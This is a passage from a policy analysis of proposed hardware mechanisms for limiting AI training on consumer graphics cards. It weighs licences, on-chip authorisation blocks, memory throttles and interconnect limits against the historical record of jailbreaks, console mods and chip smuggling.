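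The plan would revisit this if consumer hardware production seemed on course to roughly double, which would happen in the mid-2030s at present growth rates. Governments could then cap production and let companies trade permits, have companies redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI, or do both. If they did both, the cap would apply only to ordinary chips, and companies could make unlimited numbers of redesigned ones.

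Once the number of devices in use had doubled, training a frontier model would take 2.5% to 5% of them, assuming it needed as much computing as it does today. Using that many would still be very hard to hide, so the trigger leaves a fairly wide margin. Better training methods could narrow that margin even if the number of devices didn't grow.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has drafted a stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would limit the scale of training and verify the limits by tracking AI chips. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplications. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP, and would monitor runs above 10²² FLOP. Any group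 of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

MIRI chose these thresholds to exclude most household use. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, by the Washington think tank IAPS, estimates that data-centre chips were about three times as fast as consumer graphics cards at training large models in 2025. On that estimate, 16 H100s match about 48 gaming cards, and few homes have more than one or two.

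A wealthy buyer could have thousands of cards. IAPS also considered a buyer who stockpiled consumer cards to get round US export controls. That buyer would not keep up with frontier developers, but could quickly reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

Other proposals give consumer cards less attention, including CNAS's 2024 scheme, which was designed for data-centre chips and gives consumer cards only a limited role. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) think governments could probably exempt consumer cards altogether, provided they took some steps to prevent stockpiling and large-scale use. Aarne and Petrie expect inspectors and intelligence agencies to notice if a state or large company used such cards in bulk, and they doubt that training a very powerful model across home computers will ever be feasible.

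They also consider whether even a few cards could be dangerous if malicious users had them. In that case, they argue, a restriction would come too late, because nobody could realistically recall the unrestricted cards that people already own. Limits on new cards would hardly hamper malicious users and would probably not be worth imposing.

This objection is weaker against Plan A, which treats today's stock of consumer hardware as tolerable and focuses on future growth. Old cards would not defeat a redesign under this plan, because it only has to stop the total from rising much further. But if the aim is to stop a small group of criminals from training AI, one unrestricted second-hand card may be all they need.

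### Games, chatbots and training share their arithmetic

A chip running a language model with *N* parameters performs about 2*N* operations for each token of text, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training starts with the same calculation, then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about 4*N* more operations per token. So about a third of the arithmetic in training is the same as in running the model, and most of the rest is also matrix multiplication.

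Games rely on the same circuits. They need fast 32-bit arithmetic to draw a scene, and many also use the tensor cores to run a small neural network that sharpens the picture. According to Nvidia's published figures, an RTX 4090's ordinary circuits perform about 83 trillion 32-bit operations a second, while its tensor cores perform 165 trillion at the precision normally used for training. Even without tensor cores, the card could therefore train at about half its official peak speed.

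Some training at home is also harmless, such as when hobbyists adapt existing models to draw in a particular style. This is called fine-tuning, and it typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train the original model, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). MIRI's thresholds allow for this because they apply to a run's total FLOP, but a single card can count only its own. If 1,000 cards shared a run of 10²⁴ FLOP equally, each would perform 10²¹, a tenth of the amount at which monitoring begins. Ansari cites a RAND analysis of the model BLOOM, whose training took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP and could in theory have been disguised as 58 separate runs of 10²² each.

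A card could try to recognise training by its pattern of activity, but the experiments with disguised workloads showed that a recogniser that catches familiar disguises may miss new ones. The distinction between training and running models may also become less useful. Ansari notes that the two are growing more alike, and that developers increasingly improve a model's answers by giving it more computing while it runs. Even a limit that recognised training perfectly would not restrict that extra computing.

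### Licences that expire

Petrie's 2024 design avoids the recognition problem by limiting all use of a chip. It sits in firmware, and an update could add it to some data-centre chips already in service. Licences of this kind generally work as follows:

1. The chip generates a random number.
2. The owner sends the number to a licensing authority.
3. The authority signs a licence containing that number and a permitted amount of use.
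4. The chip checks the signature and adds the amount to its allowance, which runs down as the chip works.

The random number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. The method is called offline licensing because the chip does not need an internet connection; the owner can carry the messages on a memory stick. RAND has described a version in which a chip slows to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires. Ansari reports that RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, which activates extra processor features for customers who pay.

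Offline licensing suits a data centre, where a company can renew thousands of licences as a routine task. At home, it would have to allow for people who go months without renewing. An allowance that let someone play games for four hours a day over three months, or about 360 hours, would also cover 15 days of continuous training. A smaller allowance would permit less training, but more gamers would forget to renew in time and find their cards slowed to 1% of normal speed.

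The authority could instead grant everyone large allowances and refuse renewal only to suspects. It would then need another way to learn who was training, because the licence does not provide that information.

### Authorisation blocks across the chip

A firmware licence fails if an attacker can change or take over the firmware. A 2025 design by Petrie instead puts thousands of copies of the licence check into the chip's circuits. Each copy is a small block that checks licences independently, keeps its own usage allowance and controls a piece of logic the chip needs. When the allowance runs out, the block disrupts that logic and the chip produces errors.

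Ansari says each block takes about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore take 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. On a cheaper gaming chip with a quarter as many transistors, they would take up 2%, unless its maker used fewer blocks.

Physically removing the restriction would require disabling a great many blocks on every chip. But the blocks share a design, so an error in how they check licences could let an attacker defeat all of them at once. They are also spread across the chip without a protective enclosure. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against voltage glitches and against attackers who infer secret keys from power consumption. There might be room for better defences, since tripling the size of each block would still use only 1.5% of an H100.

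Blocks placed across the whole chip would stop games as well as training. A maker could put them only around the tensor cores, so that an unlicensed card could still render graphics normally. But the card would lose the feature that sharpens images in games, and it could still train AI models on its ordinary circuits.

### Limits on connecting chips

Large training runs need many chips working together, so another approach is to restrict how they communicate. In a request for comment, the US agency that runs export controls raised the idea of limiting communication outside an approved group of chips to less than 1 gigabyte a second. RAND's similar "Fixed Set" proposal would let a chip communicate quickly only with other chips chosen in advance.

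This design would be the least intrusive for gamers, because a gaming PC usually has one graphics card. But the card must still exchange data quickly with its own computer, which can pass the data on to other cards. GeForce cards already lack direct card-to-card transfer, and owners can still use several together by sending data through the computer, which is slower.

Newer training methods also need less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. In one run, INTELLECT-1, the sites exchanged results once every 38 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, a 10-billion-parameter model takes up 20 gigabytes. Sending it at 1 gigabyte a second would take 20 seconds, less than 1% of the 38 minutes, so the proposed limit would barely slow this kind of training.

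The limit could still matter within each site. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A model with 10 billion parameters would therefore need 160 gigabytes, enough to fill five 32-gigabyte cards, and those cards would have to exchange data far more often than once every 38 minutes. A limit on connections is therefore most effective against models too large for one card, and least effective against small models or sites that already have a group of unrestricted chips.

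### Slowing the chip's memory

Another design restricts a graphics chip's internal memory to slow an AI system that might be misbehaving in a data centre. Some of the same circuits could also limit training.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* proposes four throttles. Three act on the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares, and the fourth acts on smaller memories beside the processing units. The table gives the loss of speed at the strongest setting tested in simulations of Nvidia's A100. The last column counts flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit.

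| Throttle | Loss when reading a prompt | Loss when writing an answer | Extra flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% | About 5,100 |
| Fewer responses from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% | About 10,400 |
| Longer delay before the L2 cache responds | 3% | 80% | About 10,700 |
| Fewer simultaneous uses of the smaller memories | 63% | 17% | None |

The throttles affect reading and writing differently because a model reads many tokens at once but writes them one at a time. Reading involves large matrix multiplications that reuse the same data, so a smaller cache forces the chip to fetch it more often. Writing takes less calculation per piece of data, so the chip has little to do while it waits for a delayed response.

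Training would probably slow down in the same way because it works like reading in this respect, although the simulations did not include it. If so, a home card with a smaller cache could still write a chatbot's answers at nearly full speed, but it would be slow to train a model or read a long document. The throttle would then slow training without much slowing one part of running a model, which most of the other designs cannot do.

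The simulations also included six programs unrelated to language models, covering scientific computing, format conversion and graphics. The memory throttles generally slowed these far less than the AI work, except for one scientific program that relied heavily on the smaller memories. Disabling processing units slowed nearly everything. However, the programs were short Nvidia demonstrations, and a modern game may use the cache more heavily.

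The throttles could take full effect in less than a thousandth of a second, but something has to turn them on. Princeton's Haiyue Ma and colleagues, who designed them, suggest either a detector on the chip or a signed message from a trusted authority. A detector raises the recognition problem again, and an owner can block a message by taking the computer offline. A version for home computers would probably have to start slow and speed up only with permission, which would make it another kind of licence.

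The design also relies on the untested assumption that attackers with physical access to the chip cannot alter its circuits.

### Chips built without the capability

Astral Codex Ten describes Plan A's redesigned chips only as unable to train AI. One way to build them would be to leave out something that training needs and other uses do not, such as a large memory. A card with 16 gigabytes can play most games but could train a model of only about 1 billion parameters, at 16 bytes per parameter. The same card could run a model of over 20 billion parameters stored at half a byte each, so limiting memory would restrict training much more than running models.

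A limit could also target numerical precision. People often run models with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers, while training has traditionally used 16 or 32 bits, so a chipmaker could build tensor cores that handle only the shorter numbers. But developers have since learned to train with shorter numbers too. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of the training of its V3 model. The chip would also still need 32-bit circuits for games, and training could run on those more slowly.

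An exploit cannot restore parts that are physically missing from a card. Leaving parts out reduces how much training the card can do, but does not make training impossible. It also prevents some lawful uses, such as editing very large videos, and buyers who never intended to train anything would still be paying for a weaker card.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a cheaper approach, encouraging makers to sell most consumer chips in devices that, like game consoles, make it difficult to run arbitrary software. A small tax on general-purpose chips or fast networking might be enough. People who only wanted to play games would buy the restricted devices, leaving fewer unrestricted chips for stockpilers to collect. The restriction depends on a console-style check that software is approved, so the chip itself could still train AI models, and buyers willing to pay the tax could still get unrestricted hardware.

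### How ready the designs are

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for controlling AI computing on a four-step scale:

- **Currently deployable:** working prototypes or products exist.
- **Near-term:** the mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research.
- **Requires R&D:** the idea is plausible, but nobody has a working prototype.
- **Speculative:** there is no clear way to build it.

| Design | Where it sits | What it limits | Rating by Ansari |
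|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licence | Firmware, supported by security circuits | Total use | Near-term in basic forms; R&D to resist determined attackers |
| Authorisation blocks | Circuits across the chip | Total use, or use of chosen parts | Requires R&D |
| Limits on connecting chips | The chip or the network around it | Size of a group | Speculative on the chip; near-term outside it |
| Memory throttles | Memory circuits | Speed of some kinds of work | Not rated; simulated only |
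| Chips without the capability | Missing circuits | Amount of training per card | Not rated |

The mechanisms rated as currently deployable include cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring, site inspections and export controls. Nearly all depend on a company, a large building or a border crossing. Few would reveal what someone was doing with a graphics card at home, so a restriction on home training would have to rely mostly on the less mature designs.

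Those designs would take an estimated 5.5 to 8 years to become widespread. Ansari cites CNAS's estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to fully develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread. If consumer hardware reached Plan A's trigger in 2035, work on the new chips would have to begin between 2027 and mid-2029 for them to be common by then. The production cap might cover a delay, and Astral Codex Ten expects governments to tax consumer hardware briefly until companies finish the redesign.

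### Homes and data centres

In a data centre, a firmware limit can be useful even if the chips' owner is able to get past it. Ansari argues that AI chips do not have to be tamper-proof, so long as tampering leaves evidence. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check seals and records at nuclear sites. If a company broke into its own chips, an inspector could find the damage and the government could punish the company.

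Nobody inspects the inside of a home computer, so a broken seal there would have no consequences. The card itself would have to respond to tampering. Some proposed data-centre designs use an enclosure that detects intrusion and then erases the chip's keys or blows fuses to disable the chip permanently. On a gaming card, the same system could destroy an expensive product when an owner replaced a fan or a repair shop made a mistake.

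Resales of data-centre chips are also easier to track than resales of gaming cards. Most AI chips belong to a fairly small number of companies that already keep records for export controls, which is why Aarne and Petrie think a census could find the vast majority of them. Gaming cards are resold to strangers through online auctions, and their makers usually do not know who has them. A licence tied to the chip would stay valid when the card was sold, so a stockpiler could buy used cards in small numbers from many sellers. Aarne and Petrie suggest asking distributors to prove that a random sample of cards went to ordinary consumers, but this would cover only the first sale.

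The likely attackers differ as well. Ansari expects companies that want to avoid licensing costs to look mainly for weaknesses in firmware or to disguise their workloads. Well-funded groups outside government could also use voltage glitches on selected chips. States have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be too expensive. Home users are an exception to this ranking, because a hobbyist with about $10 of equipment has already used a voltage glitch to unlock an Nvidia mining card.

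Under an agreement between the United States and China, a firmware limit would also have to resist the government of the country where the chips are made, which Nvidia's own restrictions never had to do. That government could order a manufacturer to sign unrestricted firmware or to leave the limit out of some batches. Aarne and Petrie therefore want international oversight of production, and they describe a design for data-centre chips in which each side supplies its own security processor and the chip locks unless the two agree. They say this might, for example, raise overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Buyers of a $40,000 data-centre chip might accept that increase more readily than someone choosing between two gaming cards.

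## Does the record carry over to AI training?

*New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Nvidia's mining limiter and Apple's control over iPhone apps as examples of rules enforced by standard hardware security features, and suggests building similar systems for AI chips. The same examples could also be used to argue that such systems will fail, because miners and jailbreakers got past both.

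The pessimistic argument has four premises:

1. Skilled attackers have eventually bypassed nearly every usage restriction that they had good reason to attack.
2. A firmware limit on AI training would be the same kind of restriction.
3. Its attackers would be at least as capable and determined as earlier ones.
4. One successful bypass would defeat its purpose.

If all four are true, a firmware limit on AI training would fail, probably within a few years.

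### Rohlf's argument

Rohlf made a version of this argument in 2024, in response to proposals from RAND and CNAS to put licences on data-centre chips. Rohlf considers these mechanisms very similar to DRM in design and enforcement, but expects attackers to spend far more on them than on any iPhone jailbreak, because bypassing a chip licence could undo an export control. A state could extract the firmware and search it for flaws, or break into the computers of the engineers who wrote it. Rohlf therefore assumes that attackers will find and exploit any flaw.

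Rohlf adds that the maker would struggle to fix flaws, because the chips would be in the attackers' hands. The limit would also achieve nothing unless every sufficiently powerful chip had it, since attackers would use whichever chip was easiest to obtain.

Rohlf does not rule out a useful mechanism, but it would have to be nearly perfect, and the cost of an attack would have to grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. A limit open to a class break would not meet these conditions.

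Even a substantial unlocking cost per chip may not deter a buyer. Suppose that unlocking a $1,000 gaming card takes an hour of skilled work costing $50. Unlocking a million cards would cost $50 million and take 1,000 technicians about six months. But the cards would cost $1 billion, so unlocking them would add only 5% to the bill. The deterrent would be much stronger if unlocking destroyed half the cards, because the buyer would need two million cards to end up with one million that work.

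Ansari suggests a more useful standard for companies and other non-government attackers: bypassing the limit should cost more than complying with it. If a training licence costs $20 per card, hardly anyone will pay $50 for a bypass. If the law forbids the training, complying means giving up the model's value, which could be far more than $50 per card.

### Locks that held for years

The first premise is mostly true of the cases compared earlier. Attackers publicly bypassed 16 of the 18 restrictions, 11 of them within about four years, and the two exceptions are recent products. But a lock can be useful for a long time before it fails. The Xbox One's lock lasted more than 12 years against owners with physical access to the console, even though its designers had a games console's budget.

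Optimists also point to the Secure Enclave, the separate processor that protects the keys to an iPhone owner's data. Rohlf notes that CNAS's January 2024 report, in a section on the track record of similar technology, presents it as a counterexample to the failures, and agrees that the processor has largely withstood attacks in recent years. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) calls it highly reliable.

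The Secure Enclave is a weaker precedent than the Xbox One in one respect. It mainly protects an owner's secrets from other people, so most owners want it to work. Thieves and police have had reason to attack it, but jailbreakers could often install the software they wanted without attacking it. Attackers could also bypass a secure processor that checks training licences, without breaking it, by taking control of the part of the chip that is supposed to act on its decisions.

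How long a training limit needs to last depends on its purpose. Ansari reports that the computing used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a frontier run would need 256 times as much computing after four years, so cards unlocked then would be much less useful for frontier training. But an international agreement that slowed this growth would keep old cards useful for longer.

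A limit meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach becomes less effective over time. Developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of performance, so a group of cards that is too weak at launch to train a model with that ability might be able to do so by the time somebody unlocks them.

### Is it the same kind of restriction?

Nvidia's mining limiter was a cheap commercial measure, and PC Gamer noted before its release that it was implemented in software rather than hardware. A government that wanted to limit AI training could demand a much stronger restriction. The table lists the main differences between earlier restrictions and a limit on AI training.

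| | Earlier restrictions | Limit on AI training | Whom this favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal backing | Makers chose the restriction themselves | A government could require it and punish evasion | The limit |
| Design | Nvidia's mining limiter was in software | Engineers could redesign the chip around the limit | The limit |
| Devices needed | One unlocked console or phone was useful by itself | Large training runs need many devices at once | The limit |
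| Attackers | Mostly hobbyists, pirates and small companies, plus spyware firms for phones | Could include states with chip laboratories | The bypasser |
| Reward | Free games, more apps or mining income | Possibly a large commercial or military advantage | The bypasser |
| Older hardware | An old console could not play new games | Old unrestricted cards can still train models | The bypasser |
| Copying the result | Every miner needed an unlocked card | Anyone can copy a finished model | The bypasser |

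A legal requirement would be fairly easy to impose on new chips while few countries can make them, but it would become harder if more countries learned to. Ansari reports that fewer than two dozen facilities made the more advanced chips as of 2023. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield proposes an agreement among the states that host all production of the latest AI chips. These states could require security features in every chip, including limits on networking and a way to disable chips remotely.

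The law could also make manufacturers build the lock more carefully. Nvidia broke no rule when it mistakenly released the driver that removed its mining limit. A regulator could require independent testing and fine a company for a similar mistake. CNAS recommends that the US government hire experts to attack the mechanisms before relying on them, and offer a public prize for flaws in the security features of today's AI chips.

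#### Designs meant to withstand states

The most ambitious design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), puts an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says that the design must be open for anyone to inspect and able to resist tampering even by states, a standard that no console or graphics card in the record had to meet.

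An open design makes flaws easier to find, which helps both attackers and defenders. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, relate an anecdote about a security laboratory that does 90% of its test attacks on open hardware, partly because open systems are easier to study. The laboratory also finds that the developers of open systems are more willing to make changes in response.

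This optimistic case is partly about a different kind of lock. Petrie first proposed a firmware off-switch because it was the quickest to deploy, but *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) acknowledges that sophisticated physical attacks could defeat firmware mechanisms at a single weak point. The authorisation blocks spread across the chip are meant to remove that weakness. People who think a training limit could resist a state generally mean something like this, which would be much harder to defeat than a firmware update to ordinary gaming cards.

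The stronger designs are also a long way from mass production. *Can hardware save us from software*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype that month. When the post was written, the design was not ready for deployment and nobody was actively working on it. Ansari notes that the security features in Nvidia's H100 are meant mainly to protect customers who share a cloud computer, and do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack.

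#### Cautions from supporters

Lennart Heim, who has written extensively about governing AI through computing power, is one of the co-authors of *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The paper is broadly hopeful about checking compliance, but it gives several reasons to be cautious about doing so inside the chip:

- Nobody can add missing hardware to chips that already exist.
- One country may not trust the companies that supply another country's chips.
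- Chip designers may put performance ahead of security.

Baker and colleagues expect separate monitoring devices to avoid the worst of these problems, because engineers can design them purely for security and attach them to existing chips. But they concede that dedicated security hardware has a poor track record too. They expect attackers to be able to get around both kinds of device until research makes substantial progress.

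Government backing does not guarantee a good design either. In 1993 the US National Security Agency introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted communications but let the government decrypt them. Security researchers found fundamental flaws in it. CNAS, which supports hardware controls on AI, cites the Clipper chip as an example of what to avoid.

### Would chipmakers build a strong lock?

Microsoft had a direct financial reason to secure the Xbox One, since it lost game sales when people played pirated copies. A company that sells graphics cards would lose nothing if a customer trained an AI model on one. It might even sell more cards if the restriction were easy to bypass. *Can hardware save us from software* makes a similar point about hardware security in general, which costs a lot to develop and may not bring in much revenue.

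Nvidia publicly opposes some of the proposed controls. In 2025 it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that a built-in way to disable chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. It also argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure, so anyone who took it over could shut down hospital scanners or air-traffic systems that rely on Nvidia's chips.

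This objection is strongest against a licence that some authority can refuse to renew. An attacker who stole the authority's signing key could issue licences to anyone, and one who blocked renewals could disable chips in lawful use. A fixed limit that Nvidia discloses to buyers, like the half-speed tensor arithmetic on GeForce cards, doesn't carry the same danger because nobody can use it to switch a card off remotely.

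Nvidia also had commercial reasons to publish the statement. In July 2025 the Chinese internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed for China. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes the regulator as saying that American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches.

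China's suspicion could reduce Nvidia's sales whether or not it is correct. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the more people associate American chips with built-in enforcement, the more opportunity foreign companies have to sell alternatives that customers trust. A limit on American gaming cards could therefore lead some buyers to choose unrestricted foreign cards, unless the countries that make those cards adopted the same limit.

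#### What Nvidia accepts under pressure

A chipmaker's public objections do not necessarily show what it could build. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could build such tracking. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation.

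Nvidia announced its own location checks at the end of November 2026, shortly before its chief executive was due to testify in the Senate. Non-US neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, will have to use an Nvidia tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products so that US officials can audit them, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

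Political pressure can evidently overcome some of Nvidia's reluctance. But checking where a cloud company keeps its chips is much less intrusive than limiting what people can do with their own cards. Nvidia can also refuse to supply a cloud company that does not cooperate, while it has no comparable leverage over someone who bought a gaming card in a shop.

Governments could offer rewards as well as threats. CNAS suggests exempting chips from new export restrictions if they have approved security features, which would give companies a reason to develop them. Plan A would create a similar incentive for consumer hardware by letting companies make as many redesigned chips as they liked. But both schemes would reward companies for having the approved feature, so companies might do only enough to get it approved.

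### Who would attack it?

States are the most capable potential attackers. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a country that secretly evaded a limit its rivals obeyed might gain a significant economic or military advantage, so protection against tampering may need to be unusually reliable.

A state might not bother with gaming cards, though, because it could smuggle data-centre chips, which are better suited to training. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours to create online. While this kind of smuggling remains possible, breaking the locks on thousands of gaming cards is a poor use of a state's experts.

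Under Plan A, governments would track data-centre chips closely, so a country that wanted to cheat might turn to gaming cards instead. A successful restriction on data centres would therefore give that country more reason to break the lock on gaming cards.

A state that hosts chip production could also get a class break before any cards are sold, by sabotaging the chips during design, manufacture or packaging. Ansari considers such sabotage a more serious danger than physical attacks on individual chips, because a hidden weakness could reach an entire production run.

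Hobbyists have less money but a clearer interest in consumer cards. In 2026 they restored hidden memory on the CMP 170HX and removed the half-speed tensor limit from GeForce cards. AI was a large part of the benefit in both cases, so some hobbyists would probably attack a training limit too. They would have less reason to attack it if it allowed them to adapt small models, just as Microsoft's developer mode may have given hobbyists less reason to attack the Xbox One.

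The third premise is therefore reasonable for a worldwide agreement that covers both data centres and homes. But if states can still get better chips elsewhere, the attackers of a limit on home hardware would probably be similar to those in the existing record.

### Can AI find the flaws?

Until recently, the people attacking these locks had little help from AI, but that has begun to change. Calif, for example, used AI to help find the flaws behind its 2026 iPhone jailbreaks.

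AI could help people bypass a lock sooner even without finding any new flaws. After someone discovers a flaw, somebody still has to turn it into a tool that works reliably on other people's devices. Seven weeks after researchers published the usbliter8 flaw in older iPhones, hobbyists still had no jailbreak based on it. A model that was good at writing exploits might build such a tool quickly.

A training limit would not stop attackers from using existing models to look for ways around it. They could run a downloaded model on a restricted card or pay for one online. A company that offers its model online can refuse requests for help breaking the limit, but nobody can make a model refuse when it runs on the attacker's own computer.

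Defenders can use similar tools, and they have the advantage of seeing a chip's design before it is made. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys how AI can help engineers identify what needs protection, predict attacks, plan tests and suggest countermeasures. Much of this work is slow and labour-intensive today, and flaws that engineers miss before manufacture can remain undetected after the chip goes on sale.

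AI can also help with formal verification, which mathematically proves that a design has a particular property. A small circuit is usually easier to verify than a large program. The licence-checking circuit in Petrie's blocks needs only about 9,000 logic gates, according to Ansari, so engineers might be able to prove that it never accepts an invalid signature. The proof would cover only the design as written, so it would not show that the circuit still worked correctly during a voltage glitch.

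Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on when defenders use it to look for flaws, because nobody can correct a boot ROM after manufacture. AI is therefore likely to shorten the lives of locks that companies designed without it, but it could make new locks stronger if their makers search thoroughly enough before production.

After a chip is sold, the maker and attackers can both keep searching its firmware for flaws. CNAS proposes a security module that blocks a chip from operating unless its firmware is up to date, so owners could not stay on a flawed version. Such a module would spread repairs faster than Nvidia could in 2021, when miners kept using driver 470.05. But an attacker who had already taken control of the module could ignore the update requirement. If attackers used AI to find new bypasses every few weeks, the maker would have to issue repairs as often, and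 gamers would have to install them to keep their cards working.

### Would one bypass be enough?

One public class break usually defeats the main purpose of a console's lock, since any owner can then use the break to play copied games. But even with unlocked cards, a large training run requires somebody to assemble thousands of them, connect them, power them and keep them running for weeks or months.

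The extra work creates other opportunities to catch the offender. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks on large AI projects, only one of which is inside the chips. The others include network monitoring devices, power sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence gathering. They note that OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting staff at its partner Microsoft. Anyone on a secret project of that size could report it, including whoever unlocked the chips. This protection may weaken as AI does more of the engineering.

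Legal penalties are also more effective against a large project than against one person at home. A hobbyist can unlock a card without telling anyone, but a company would have to buy a great deal of equipment, pay its staff and explain its electricity use. If the law treated illegal training as a serious crime, its staff could all go to prison. So even an easy bypass might not lead many companies to break the limit.

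Older cards also weaken the limit, because a buyer who collects enough of them needs no bypass. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that once AI chips are spread among many small buyers, governments will find the chips much harder to control. It suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and offering them cloud computing instead. That could work for specialised AI chips, but gaming cards are made for small buyers, and many games play poorly with the delays of a remote computer.

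On this argument, the outlook is worst when one finished model is enough to cause harm. Training a model may take thousands of cards, but running it takes far fewer, and people can copy it freely. Ansari points out that nobody can recall or repair a model once its developer has released it for download. A developer can also use a large model to teach a smaller one (distillation). Someone who trained a large model illegally could therefore keep it hidden and release only the smaller one, which might run on an ordinary gaming card.

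Whether the fourth premise is true therefore depends on the limit's purpose. A government that wants to limit the total computing available for training can tolerate a few thousand unlocked cards. But if it wants to prevent anyone from having a particular dangerous model, a single group with enough unlocked cards could defeat the limit by training that model, because other people could then download it and run it on cards whose training limits still worked.

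## How much training would a limit prevent once it can be bypassed?

A bypass removes the limit only from devices whose owners use the bypass. The limit can still prevent a lot of training if few people unlock their cards and those few are not the people who most want to train.

### How many owners unlock their devices

The best early figures for phones come from Cydia, an unofficial app store that people installed after jailbreaking an iPhone. In about 2009 its creator, Jay Freeman, told the US Copyright Office that 1.6 million devices had Cydia. He counted unique device identifiers over a month, because download counts greatly overstate the number of users. In early 2013, 18.2 million devices running iOS 6 visited Cydia in the six weeks after the evasi0n jailbreak came out, according to iClarified's *18 Million Devices Were Jailbroken Before Apple Blocked Evasi0n With iOS 6.1.3* (2013).

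In about 2011, 9to5Mac's *If you need a reason to jailbreak, Cydia's founder has a few* reported an estimate that one in ten iPhones was jailbroken. The estimate apparently came from Cydia's founder, Jay Freeman, who was well placed to know but whose business depended on jailbroken phones. 9to5Mac's *App to pirate apps is installed by 40% of Jailbreakers?* reported that about 4% of iPhone users had downloaded a tool for pirating apps, according to the founder of the piracy service AppTrackr. If both figures are right, fewer than half of jailbreakers had the tool. The share of owners who unlock a device can therefore be much larger than the share who want a particular forbidden use.

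*Of the 27% of Chinese phones that cost >$500, 80% are Apples* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2014) reports that the jailbroken share of iPhones in China fell from 30% to 13% during 2013. The figures come from Umeng, an analytics company whose software was inside many popular apps and could check the phones they ran on. Umeng thought the share fell because users had become aware of the security risks. But Apple blocked the evasi0n jailbreak in March 2013 and the first iOS 7 jailbreak did not appear until 22 December, so many people who bought or updated a phone in between had no jailbreak to use.

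Later shares are far lower:

- **2016:** 0.56% of iOS devices, according to data from the security company Skycure in SANS's *Twelve Word Tuesday* (2017).
- **March 2025:** 0.04% of iOS devices and 0.25% of Android devices among one security company's customers, according to Zimperium's *Catch Me If You Can* (2025).
- **End of 2025:** one in 850 work devices, or 0.12%, in a sample of over 1.7 million phones and tablets, according to Jamf's *Security 360* (2026).

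The last two figures probably understate the share among all owners. They come from companies whose software protects employers' data, and an employee with a jailbroken phone may lose access to work systems. Unlocking tools are also designed to evade this kind of software. The difference between Zimperium's and Jamf's figures doesn't show that jailbreaking increased during 2025, because the two companies have different customers.

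Data on consoles are scarcer. About 1.4% of Wiis had the Homebrew Channel four years after the console's launch. For the Xbox 360, the best evidence is a wave of bans in November 2009, when Microsoft cut modified consoles off from Xbox Live. Press estimates in Digital Trends' *Microsoft barring modded Xboxes from Xbox Live* ranged from 600,000 to 1 million banned players, which would be 3% to 5% of the service's just over 20 million members. Microsoft told The Register only that it had banned "a small percentage" (*Microsoft boots modders off Xbox Live*, 2009), and the digital-rights group EFF notes that Microsoft rejected the figure of 1 million. The bans also missed modified consoles that owners kept offline.

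### What deterred people

Microsoft had warned owners a year before the bans. A banned console could never connect to Xbox Live again, but it still worked offline, according to Advanced Television's *Xbox pirates 'must buy new box'* (2009). Anyone who wanted to play online had to buy another console, which could easily cost more than the roughly $100 that shops typically charged for the modification. The bans also came just as one of the year's most anticipated multiplayer games went on sale. Many owners sold their banned consoles on eBay and Craigslist, to buyers who then couldn't use them on Xbox Live.

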